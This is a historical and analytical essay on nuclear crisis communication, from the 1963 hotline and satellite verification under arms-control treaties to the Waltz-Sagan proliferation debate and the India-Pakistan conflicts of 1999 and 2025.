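In October 1962, Washington and Moscow still had no quick way to write to each other. Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October, offering to remove the missiles from Cuba, reached the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington), according to the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). The embassy had to translate the letter and cable it to Washington in sections, and the last section arrived about eleven hours after the embassy received the letter. By the next morning Moscow was broadcasting a new demand, and Kennedy's advisers had to work out when Khrushchev had sent each message.

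On 28 October Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the missiles from Cuba over the radio to save time. Kennedy answered the broadcast before the official text reached him (Kennedy 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). Radio was fast, but anyone could listen, so it could not carry the secret promise about the missiles in Turkey.

### A teletype, not a red telephone

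According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested a direct line between the American and Soviet leaders in 1958. The United States formally proposed one in April 1962, but the talks stalled until the missile crisis showed the need for a line. The two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

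The hotline was a pair of teleprinter terminals, not the red telephone of popular legend. A telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki connected them, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. The backup was useful because a Danish bulldozer operator and a Finnish farmer each cut the cable by accident. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English. Each government made the coding tapes for its own messages and gave them to the other's embassy, so neither had to reveal the ciphers it used elsewhere.

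The planners first considered a telephone but chose text, which gave both sides time to think. Simon and Simon explain that the planners worried a leader speaking aloud might lose his temper, phrase something badly or decide too quickly, and that an interpreter might make it worse.

### Two wars in the Middle East

Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June 1967, and Premier Kosygin's first message arrived in Washington at 7:59 that morning. The State Department records it as the first substantive message on the hotline. President Johnson approved a reply at 8:47. Washington sent it at 8:57 and Moscow had it at 8:59, according to the notes on Johnson (1967), *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*. The reply took most of an hour to prepare and two minutes to transmit. The two sides had exchanged 20 messages by 10 June.

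The most useful exchange came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin that the American aircraft flying towards it were only going to investigate. Soviet officers could see the aircraft but could not tell their purpose, so even a one-sentence message could correct a dangerous misunderstanding.

On 10 June Kosygin used the hotline to warn that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones, unless Israel stopped its advance within hours. Johnson replied politely and moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The fighting stopped that day, after Israel had taken the Golan Heights.

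Both leaders later praised the hotline, but Simon and Simon judge it a poor tool for negotiation, partly because its messages can arrive before the diplomatic reports that leaders need in order to understand them. Neither side used it for more than three weeks after 12 May, when Moscow helped to start the crisis by giving Egypt false information about Israeli troops on the Syrian border. Johnson proposed parallel action through ordinary channels on 28 May but got no answer.

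In October 1973 Israeli forces kept advancing in Egypt after the superpowers had arranged a ceasefire. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev's protest, the *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), arrived by hotline at 12:36 p.m. on 23 October. Nixon answered 34 minutes later, but the quick exchange did not resolve the dispute. Brezhnev blamed Israel and vouched for the Arabs, while Nixon said that Egypt had broken the ceasefire. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Secretary of State Kissinger had given Israel what the archive calls a "virtual green light" for violations, so Brezhnev had good reason to doubt American assurances.

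The next night, the Soviet ambassador passed Washington a letter from Brezhnev, which proposed a joint force to impose the ceasefire and said that Moscow might act alone if Washington refused. Nixon called this a "scarcely veiled threat", according to the Nixon Foundation (2014). His advisers decided that words would not be enough and put American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, on higher alert. Moscow did not send troops. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, argues from declassified documents that the episode was bad crisis management, not a Soviet plan to weaken American influence. If so, the two leaders misread each other even though they could communicate directly.

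### Rules for accidents and ships

The superpowers did better when they agreed in advance what to report. In an agreement on nuclear accidents signed on 30 September 1971, each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects on its missile-warning screens if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to give notice of missile tests that went beyond its territory towards the other. A companion agreement added satellite circuits to the hotline, but they did not start working until January 1978, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*.

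The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 was meant to stop American and Soviet warships from playing Chicken with each other. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and not to aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review incidents, which kept most complaints away from politicians. But the agreement could not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because Moscow denied their right to sail through Soviet coastal waters.

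In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Their staff exchange routine notices, such as the date and launch area of a missile test, and leave emergencies to the hotline. A notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar, and Norway's notice of a rocket launch in 1995 did not reach them.

### When talking does not help

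Launch notices have an advantage over reassurances, because the other side can check them. In the earlier example of the known attacker, the state holds back as long as it thinks the chance of being struck anyway is below 18.5 percent. Suppose a crisis has raised its estimate to 25 percent, and its rival says that no attack is coming. A peaceful rival would certainly say this, but a rival planning a surprise attack might say it too. If four out of five such attackers would say it, the estimate falls only to 21 percent, and the state still strikes first.

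Now suppose the rival also leaves its bombers unarmed where satellites can see them, and only one in three rivals planning an attack would accept that handicap. The estimate falls to 10 percent, and the state holds back. The rival can use a hotline to explain the step and ask for one in return, but the message would do little to reassure the state without the step itself.

One side may also prefer not to talk. In a version of Schelling's map puzzle, two parachutists had to find each other, and only one knew where the other had landed. The one who knew did nearly all the walking. Schelling saw that a government might likewise refuse to discuss limits on a war, so that its rival would be too frightened to start one.

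American officials have had similar trouble with China. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, and American diplomats telephoned for hours before they reached anyone. In August 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. Chinese analysts have compared crisis channels to a seat belt that tempts the driver to speed. On this view, American ships and aircraft would come closer to China if Washington were sure it could always resolve an accident by talking.

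Officials in Beijing may also stay silent because they cannot say anything until the party leadership has agreed on a position. That may explain the delay in 2001 better than a wish to frighten Washington, but an American officer waiting for an answer cannot tell whether the silence is a tactic.

### The channels in 2026

The American and Russian presidents can still reach each other. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that their special line was not in use, but Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin have since spoken by telephone several times. Routine exchanges have declined more. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor (Perry World House, 2026). In 2023 Russia had already stopped sending most of the notices the treaty required, though it promised to keep announcing missile launches under a separate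 1988 agreement.

Perry World House doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three nuclear powers, and sees more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing have started with AI in general, announcing in September 2026 a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government used "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement.

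The incident channel was still a plan on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way to send rapid warnings of serious incidents (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments also intend to exchange methods for testing advanced models. The 1971 agreement listed the events that each side had to report. The September announcements did not define an AI incident or specify who in Beijing or Washington would have the authority to answer.

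## Satellites and mutual knowledge of arsenals

Governments that can talk to each other still need a way to check each other's claims, and in the early 1950s the United States had almost no way to check Soviet ones. According to Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, the best American maps of some Soviet regions dated from tsarist times. The United States stopped sending in agents with forged papers in 1954 because the KGB had caught most of them. Returning prisoners had described many Soviet military sites, but they could not report what the Soviet Union had built since they left.

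With so little evidence, American officials tended to plan for the worst. In October 1950 the CIA warned President Truman that Moscow was preparing for "major hostilities". Truman's journals suggest that he seriously considered striking first while the Soviet Union was still weak, and General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command was among those who favoured this. Muszyński-Sulima attributes much of this fear to bad intelligence. Better intelligence would not have removed all of it, since Stalin's armies had occupied eastern Europe. But the case for preventive war rested on a belief that the Soviet Union would soon be stronger than the United States, which officials could check with photographs.

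The first scare came in the mid-1950s, when American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range bombers by the end of the decade. Congress paid for extra B-52s to close this "bomber gap". The Air Force floated cameras across the Soviet Union under balloons, but it recovered only 54 of 516, and only 34 of those had taken useful pictures. The U-2, a spy plane that flew higher than Soviet fighters could reach, did much better. Its first flights over the Soviet Union, in July 1956, found no sign of a fleet that large.

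### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American newspapers credited him with hundreds of launchers, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

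Eisenhower knew from U-2 photographs that Khrushchev was exaggerating, but he would not reveal the evidence. The evidence was also incomplete, because the U-2 had photographed only narrow strips of a huge country. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, and Eisenhower ended the flights. Gresham recounts how Corona, the first successful spy satellite, replaced them that August. The satellite dropped its film in a capsule with a parachute, and an aircraft caught the capsule in mid-air. Corona's first successful mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together.

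The table shows how far estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers then fell. The 1959 forecast, by the Air Force's intelligence chief, comes from Weapons and Warfare. The 1961 figures come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, and the 1963 count comes from a later estimate that the department also published.

| Estimate | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
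|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, November 1959 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 100 | About 250 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | No figure | 75–125 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, October 1963 | | | 105–120 |

The 1959 forecast for 1961 was at least seven times too high. Even the figure of 10 to 25 was probably too high, since the first Soviet missile had only a few launch pads.

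Analysts searched satellite photographs for launch sites laid out like those at the Soviet test ranges. By September 1961 they had good coverage of just over half the area where missiles were most likely to be, and had found five confirmed or possible sites for intercontinental missiles, two of them in places nobody had suspected. The remaining area could have held more sites, but hardly enough to match the old forecast of 185 launchers. At eight launchers per site, as planned for the newer missiles, that forecast would have required about 23 sites. If each site had an even chance of being in the covered area, analysts would have had about a one in 200 chance of finding five or fewer.

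The Soviet Union had been building missiles, but mostly shorter-range ones. According to the same estimate, it had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. West Europeans therefore had much less reason than Americans to feel relieved.

The correction came too late to stop Kennedy from speeding up American missile programmes in the spring of 1961. President Johnson said in 1967 that space photography had been worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme, because "tonight we know how many missiles the enemy has." He added that earlier guesses had been far off and that the country had built things it did not need.

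### Why Moscow put up with it

At a summit in Geneva in 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Khrushchev rejected this "Open Skies" plan. The KGB already had little trouble learning about American bases, so the Soviet Union would have revealed far more than it learned.

Two years later the Soviet Union sent Sputnik over the United States without asking permission, which made it awkward to claim that a country's airspace extended into orbit. American officials compared observing a country from space to observing its coast from the high seas, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space*. Soviet officials called satellite reconnaissance espionage and tried to have it banned in a draft declaration of principles on space, according to the CIA's *Draft Report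 on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*.

In private, Soviet officials soon became less hostile to spy satellites. *Soviet Outer Space Policy*, a State Department memo by Hughes from Khrushchev's last year in power, reported that they had come to accept the satellites as a fact of life. The Soviet Union was developing its own and presumably wanted to protect them. Khrushchev had also suggested that satellites removed the need for other disarmament controls and for American flights over Cuba. Hughes expected Moscow to eventually argue for satellites as the only form of inspection, which would keep foreign inspectors out of the country.

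American officials made it easier for Soviet leaders to tolerate satellite photography of their country by saying little about it. They worried that if they discussed it openly, the Soviets would have to object. No president officially acknowledged the practice until Carter did in 1978.

### National technical means

In 1972 the two governments made this tolerance a legal obligation in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the interim agreement on offensive missiles. Under both agreements, each side would check the other's compliance by "national technical means", a term that included a state's own satellites and sensors, though neither text mentioned satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors, and not to deliberately hide anything in a way that impeded checking. Ordinary construction work could continue as before.

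The United States and the Soviet Union did not always agree on what counted as hiding weapons. In the 1970s, American crews strengthening Minuteman silos put shelters over them to keep out the weather, and the Soviets complained that the shelters blocked their satellites' view. The two sides discussed such complaints in a private commission, and the Americans eventually switched to smaller shelters.

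Both countries could have attacked satellites, the United States with Thor missiles and the Soviet Union with "killer" satellites. E-International Relations reports the historian John Lewis Gaddis's view that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to destroy American satellites in a war but would tolerate them until then. The pledge of non-interference therefore offered little protection in wartime, but it suited both sides in peacetime, and they repeated it in five more agreements between 1974 and 1991 (Brookings, 2016).

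### What satellites could not count

Satellites could easily count missile silos because building them required large excavations. A Minuteman silo was about 24 metres deep and nearly 8 metres across, and *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) calculates that each one left about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Missile submarines came from a few known shipyards, and bombers parked in the open. The 1972 agreement limited launchers largely because satellites could count them. Satellites could not see missiles in storage or count the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

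The negotiators of SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range weapons, counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads that its type had released in tests, which each side could observe. An SS-18 counted as carrying ten even if it carried one. The Soviet Union also gave figures for its own forces, which it had refused to do in the earlier talks. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but both countries followed its provisions until 1986 without any inspectors, as Morić and Korda point out.

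Soviet leaders first let American inspectors into their missile bases under the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles. START I added inspections to count warheads, and New START, which took effect in 2011, refined them. An inspector chose one missile at short notice. The hosts could cover its warheads but had to let the inspector count them, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, including ten of this kind.

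Ten random inspections a year will probably catch large-scale cheating. If a country puts extra warheads on one missile in ten, inspectors have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of those missiles in the first year and an 88 percent chance over two years. If it puts them on one missile in a hundred, ten inspections will miss the cheating about nine times out of ten, but the country will have gained very few warheads.

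Each side also sent a complete set of data every six months, and together they exchanged about 2,000 notices a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START treaty*. This information made satellites more useful because analysts could compare each picture with what the other government had declared. A single launcher outside its declared location would be evidence of a violation.

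Satellites could not show what a government meant to do with its weapons. American analysts had been counting Soviet silos for 15 years when Team B, a panel of outside experts reviewing CIA estimates, accused Moscow in 1976 of preparing to win a nuclear war.

### Pictures as targets

*Spying from Space* points out that knowing what an enemy is doing is as useful for attack as for defence, though President Carter claimed that spy satellites fostered peace. The September 1961 estimate was useful for both, because it showed Americans that they were not behind and rested on photographs of a small number of unprotected Soviet launchers. That same month Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, was promoting a plan to destroy the Soviet long-range force in a small surprise attack. In October Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric publicly declared that the United States had nuclear superiority. Khrushchev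 could no longer bluff about his missiles, and he sent some to Cuba the next year, probably in part to redress the balance.

A country loses little by letting a rival count weapons that the rival cannot destroy. The Soviet Union was in that position by about 1970. Even then, the superpowers' knowledge of each other's arsenals was unequal. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, writes that by 1980 the Soviet Union lagged far behind in satellites for intelligence and early warning.

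China was vulnerable for much longer. In the 1990s it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, and it protected them partly by keeping their number and locations secret. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of finding each of 20 missiles, it would have only a 12 percent chance of finding them all. A treaty that made China declare every location would raise that to 100 percent. China's refusal to share data therefore made military sense, although to American officials it could look like a way to hide a buildup.

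In 2021, researchers outside government used commercial satellite pictures to find 320 new missile silos in China (Korda, *Eyes in the Sky*, 2026). A force that size depends less on secrecy to survive, because an attacker aiming two warheads at each silo would need 640 and might not know which silos held missiles. The pictures did not show why China wanted the silos, and Perry World House still describes its motives as uncertain.

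### After New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation and said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data, treaty notices and measurements from missile tests, and the United States did the same. The treaty had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. When it expired on 5 February 2026, no binding limits remained and no talks on new ones were under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026).

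American intelligence could still detect a good deal after the suspension. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, but concluded that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Inspectors could have helped settle that question by counting the warheads on missiles they chose.

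Without inspectors, the hardest change to measure is "uploading", which means putting spare warheads on existing weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimate what each country could add:

| Weapons | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 warheads, with much time and labour | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | Realistically 400 to 500, over many months | 200 to 300 |
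| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons, starting within days or weeks | Hundreds, relatively quickly |

Both arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation thinks a maximum upload highly unlikely. Satellite images may show crews working at a silo but not whether they are adding warheads or doing repairs. Planners who cannot tell may assume the worst, as their predecessors did in the 1950s.

The promise not to interfere with satellites lapsed along with the limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if something now blinded an early-warning satellite, analysts might suspect that an attack had begun. The 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests still prohibits interference, but only with the means of checking that treaty.

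### What anyone can buy

Companies now sell satellite pictures that show details about 30 centimetres across. American government satellites can show details of 10 centimetres or smaller, as outsiders learned in 2019 when President Trump posted a secret photograph of a failed Iranian launch. Commercial radar satellites also work at night and through cloud. A government can publish a picture it has bought without revealing what its own satellites can do, an option Eisenhower did not have during the missile gap.

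Commercial satellite images can replace much of the counting of silos, bombers and submarines in port, but not the counting of warheads. Morić and Korda examined an image of a submarine with its hatches open and could not tell whether the bumps inside were missile canisters or protective seals. They propose that governments cooperate with each other's satellite monitoring, for instance by opening a chosen silo as a satellite passes overhead, or by uncovering a missile's warheads. The images would not show which warheads were real and which were decoys, but the count would still set an upper limit on the number of real ones. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that a state could prove its restraint without a treaty, using public data and widely available monitoring tools.

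Either scheme needs a government that wants outsiders to look at its arsenal. When Putin suspended New START, he complained that the Americans were seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" while trying to get into its nuclear facilities. If a government opened a silo for a commercial satellite to photograph, any other customer could see it too. Customers also depend on the satellite companies and the governments that regulate those companies. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that it had been providing.

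## Two nuclear rivals or many

For most of the Cold War, American and Soviet analysts each had to watch only one arsenal that could destroy their country. Waltz thought this simplicity helped keep the peace. He also thought nuclear weapons made any pair of enemies more careful, and he concluded in 1981 that the gradual spread of these weapons to more countries would be welcome. The first argument is based on the number of rivals and the second on the effect of the weapons themselves, so they can lead to different predictions for a world with nine nuclear powers.

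### Bipolarity or the bomb

Waltz argued that bipolarity, a system dominated by two great powers, reduces miscalculation, which he considered the usual cause of war. When there are five or six great powers, a government planning a war has to guess which of the others will fight, and on which side. With only two, each relies mainly on its own forces. In 1978 the Soviet Union accounted for over 90 percent of the Warsaw Pact's military spending and the United States for about 60 percent of NATO's, so no ally could have changed the balance much by defecting. Each superpower also knew that the other was its main enemy and that it could not count on anyone else to deal with it.

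The argument about weapons does not depend on how many great powers there are. A ruler who might lose several cities gains little from a careful estimate of the enemy's strength, in South Asia as in Europe. Waltz expected the world to have ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states someday. He preferred slow spread to no spread, because some countries would otherwise face ruinous conventional arms races. He also preferred it to fast spread, because new nuclear states need time to learn the limits the weapons place on them.

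In 1981 he could hold both views because he argued that new arsenals would leave the world bipolar, since allies cannot pool nuclear forces when any decision to use them may be suicidal. But he also argued that uncertainty about alliances causes wars while uncertainty about retaliation prevents them. He thought British and French weapons strengthened deterrence by giving Moscow more to worry about. He can be right about both kinds of uncertainty only if nuclear weapons make the possible losses so obvious that nobody gambles on a favourable guess, and in that case bipolarity adds little. The superpowers' record cannot separate the effects of bipolarity from those of nuclear weapons, because both were present from 1949.

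### Why Sagan distrusts armed forces

Sagan's *More Will Be Worse*, his half of a book-length debate with Waltz, sets out three requirements for stable deterrence between two states. While one state is still building its first weapons, the other must not start a preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger. Both must then have forces that can survive a first strike. Neither arsenal can be prone to accidental or unauthorised use.

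Waltz expects states to meet these requirements because doing so is clearly in their interest. Sagan objects that states depend on military organisations to meet them, and that large organisations follow routines and contain units with their own interests. For example, a policy that suits a bomber command can endanger the country.

He expects officers to favour preventive war more than civilians do. Officers who think war is inevitable would rather fight it while they are ahead, and they are trained to defeat an enemy, not to govern what is left. In August 1953 General Twining warned the other American chiefs of staff that the country would soon be entrusting its survival to "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians." An Air War College study called Project Control proposed taking control of Soviet airspace and threatening massive bombing unless Moscow left eastern Europe and gave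 up its alliance with China. In November 1954 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Arthur Radford, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee a good outcome to a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons.

Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive war. Truman publicly called it a weapon of dictators, and in 1950 he fired the head of the Air War College for recommending it to the press. Eisenhower had no moral objection, but in June 1954 he asked a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" He imagined the land from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government.

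Some civilians also proposed preventive attacks. Truman's navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called for preventive war. In the early 1960s, officials under Kennedy and Johnson asked Moscow to join or tolerate an attack on China's nuclear sites, and one of their main reasons for dropping the idea was that the Soviet Union might retaliate. Sagan argues that the military's case for preventive war might have prevailed under weaker civilian control, not that the United States came close to starting one.

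No country has yet tried to disarm a nuclear power this way, but several have attacked states that had no bomb. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, and Waltz thought this made Arab governments more determined to build weapons. American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities have not succeeded so far, according to Perry World House. This pattern fits Waltz's view that even a crude arsenal protects its owner. It also gives a state without nuclear weapons a reason to build them quickly, and its enemies a reason to attack before it finishes, which is the danger that Sagan's first requirement addresses.

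Sagan argues that armed services would rather buy more weapons than protect the ones they have from attack. American admirals feared that missile submarines would take money from ships, and the Polaris programme's supporters needed the backing of a civilian committee. In 1956 General LeMay ranked the intercontinental missile sixth among the Air Force's priorities, behind four aircraft and a cruise missile. The Americans tapped a seabed cable that carried the Soviet navy's unencrypted messages. The navy had marked the cable's position with a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there.

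China tested its first bomb in 1964 and had no dependable second-strike force until the early 1980s. Sagan reads the delay as evidence that military organisations neglect survivability. But nobody attacked China's arsenal in those years, so an imperfect force may deter well enough, as Waltz argued.

### Accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody planned and too fast for anyone to intervene. Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear weapons and found that safety devices could add to the danger.

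His best example comes from Thule in Greenland, where the United States had a radar to detect Soviet missiles. If the radar went silent, officers would have to work out whether a missile had hit it or a communication link had failed. The air defence command therefore installed sensors there to detect a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command also kept a B-52 armed with hydrogen bombs circling overhead to watch the base. If the bomber had crashed and one of its bombs had gone off, the sensors would have falsely indicated a Soviet attack. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs blew up and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

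Sagan also found unsafe practices during the Cuban missile crisis. Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then fired the tenth over the Pacific because the test was already scheduled. Nobody had considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret the launch. In Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without higher authority, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from investigators. On 28 October the air defence command received a false report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had inserted a test tape.

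Waltz had already answered part of this case. He pointed out that every nuclear state had got through a period when its weapons were crude and its relations with its enemies were at their worst. A small arsenal is easier to control than a large one, and a poor state might need only ten real weapons and ten dummies. He also suspected that soldiers might be more cautious than civilians, because they dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would be like.

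Sagan replied that new nuclear states would start with greater disadvantages. India and Pakistan share a border, so they would have less warning of an attack than the superpowers, which had hours in the 1950s. Countries that build bombs in secret may not be able to test safer designs. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors concluded that Iraq's planned bomb might have gone off if a rifle bullet hit it. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across its own territory. The marshal in charge knew the risks, but wanted a public success to protect the programme from political radicals.

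No accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion, so nobody can say how close any of these episodes came to causing one. Whatever the odds of an accident, Sagan recommends small arsenals with the warheads stored away from the missiles, which makes a mistaken launch much harder and a quick one impossible. China and India long kept their weapons this way. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that both may now have put a small number of warheads on missiles or submarines in peacetime.

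### From one pair to 36

A group of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two nuclear powers form one pair and nine form 36. Most of these pairs are not enemies (Britain does not need to deter France, for example), but even a small risk in each hostile pair adds up. Suppose ten pairs are hostile, and each has a one in 500 chance of nuclear war every year. One pair has a 90 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for 50 years, but the chance that all ten avoid it is 37 percent. Waltz would say that the true risk per pair is far lower, and that some of these countries would have fought large conventional wars if they had not had nuclear weapons.

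The calculation treats the pairs as independent, but a weapon meant for one rival can alarm another. Kristensen and Korda report that India has been investing more in long-range missiles that seem meant for China. Pakistan has to plan for the growth of India's arsenal whatever its purpose. Similarly, Waltz thought the light missile defence McNamara proposed against China might have prompted a Soviet response.

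More nuclear states also make it harder to tell who launched an attack. China and India now have missile submarines too, so a missile from the open ocean would implicate Moscow less clearly than it would have in the early 1970s. Waltz saw an advantage in this uncertainty. He argued that a nuclear-armed Libya would have to be cautious, because a country hit by an anonymous attack might blame Libya and strike it. But Libya would face that threat whatever it did. The threat therefore raises p in the condition for deterrence, the chance of being struck even after holding back, and makes restraint less worthwhile.

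Governments can also misread a war they are not fighting. On 28 January 1991 American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, in southern Iraq. The explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments, which had detected it by satellite, asked Washington about it. According to Sagan, Saddam Hussein had already authorised some officers to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. They could infer this if they lost all contact with the city, which conventional bombing could also have caused.

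### The border war of 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 of them. A larger battle followed two weeks later, and in August the two armies clashed again on the border of Xinjiang, in China's far west. China had attacked a superpower even though it had few means of delivering its own nuclear weapons.

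The Soviet air force then practised bombing targets built to look like Chinese nuclear facilities, and a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on them. Sagan reports that the Politburo did not approve the plan, partly because the United States put its nuclear forces on alert. The alert's influence is doubtful because Nixon ordered it to begin on 13 October, a month after Premier Kosygin met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport to calm the dispute. The purpose of the alert is still uncertain.

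Waltz cites the Soviet Union and China as enemies that nuclear weapons made cautious. They ended their conflict cautiously, but they did not begin it that way. An additional nuclear rival does not always add danger. The United States may also have made this conflict safer, because Moscow had to consider how Washington would respond before attacking China.

### Kargil and the stability–instability paradox

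In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that a stable nuclear balance could make smaller wars more likely. If neither side expects the other to start a nuclear war, each has less to fear from fighting a smaller one. This idea became known as the stability–instability paradox.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following winter, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied mountain positions above an important Indian road near Kargil. India discovered them in May 1999. It retook many of the peaks in frontal assaults and lost more than 500 soldiers, but India's government barred its aircraft from crossing the line. Under pressure from President Clinton, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed on 4 July to withdraw.

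If holding the peaks was worth 10 to Pakistan and a nuclear war would have been a loss of 10,000, Pakistan would have gone ahead unless it saw more than a one in 1,000 chance that the operation would lead to nuclear war. According to the paradox, secure arsenals push the chance below that level. But Pakistan also needed India to think the chance was higher, because otherwise India could have used its larger army to invade elsewhere, as it did when Pakistan sent fighters into Kashmir in 1965. The political scientist S. Paul Kapur argues that the paradox misdescribes South Asia because Pakistan relied on the danger that a war might turn nuclear, and a stable balance would have left it exposed to an Indian invasion.

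Kapur's account fits the conflict better, since Pakistan was the weaker side and India limited its own response. It also resembles Schelling's competition in risk-taking. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the debate in The National Interest, makes this a general objection to both Waltz and Sagan, since Sagan seems to accept that nuclear weapons would bring peace if armed forces managed them properly. The review argues that wars often start when each side expects the other to back down, as Britain and Germany did over Poland in 1939. If everyone believes that nuclear weapons make opponents give way, everyone has a reason to stand firm.

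Waltz wrote in 1981 that where territorial claims are "shadowy and disputed, deterrent writs do not run," an exception that applies to Kashmir. He could still count Kargil as a success for deterrence because the fighting stayed small. But many of the rivals that might want nuclear weapons have territorial disputes with each other, so the exception covers some of the most likely wars. Kargil also supports Sagan, since Pakistan's army planned an operation that made tactical sense but badly misjudged how India and the rest of the world would respond.

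### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, whose government denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan. Four days of air, missile and drone strikes ended with a ceasefire on 10 May.

In 1999 Indian pilots stayed on their own side of the Line of Control, but in 2025 India struck air and missile bases deep inside Pakistan, including some that Kristensen and Korda believe have nuclear roles. They add that both governments took deliberate steps to keep the war conventional. India had evidently concluded that it too could fight a limited war against a nuclear power.

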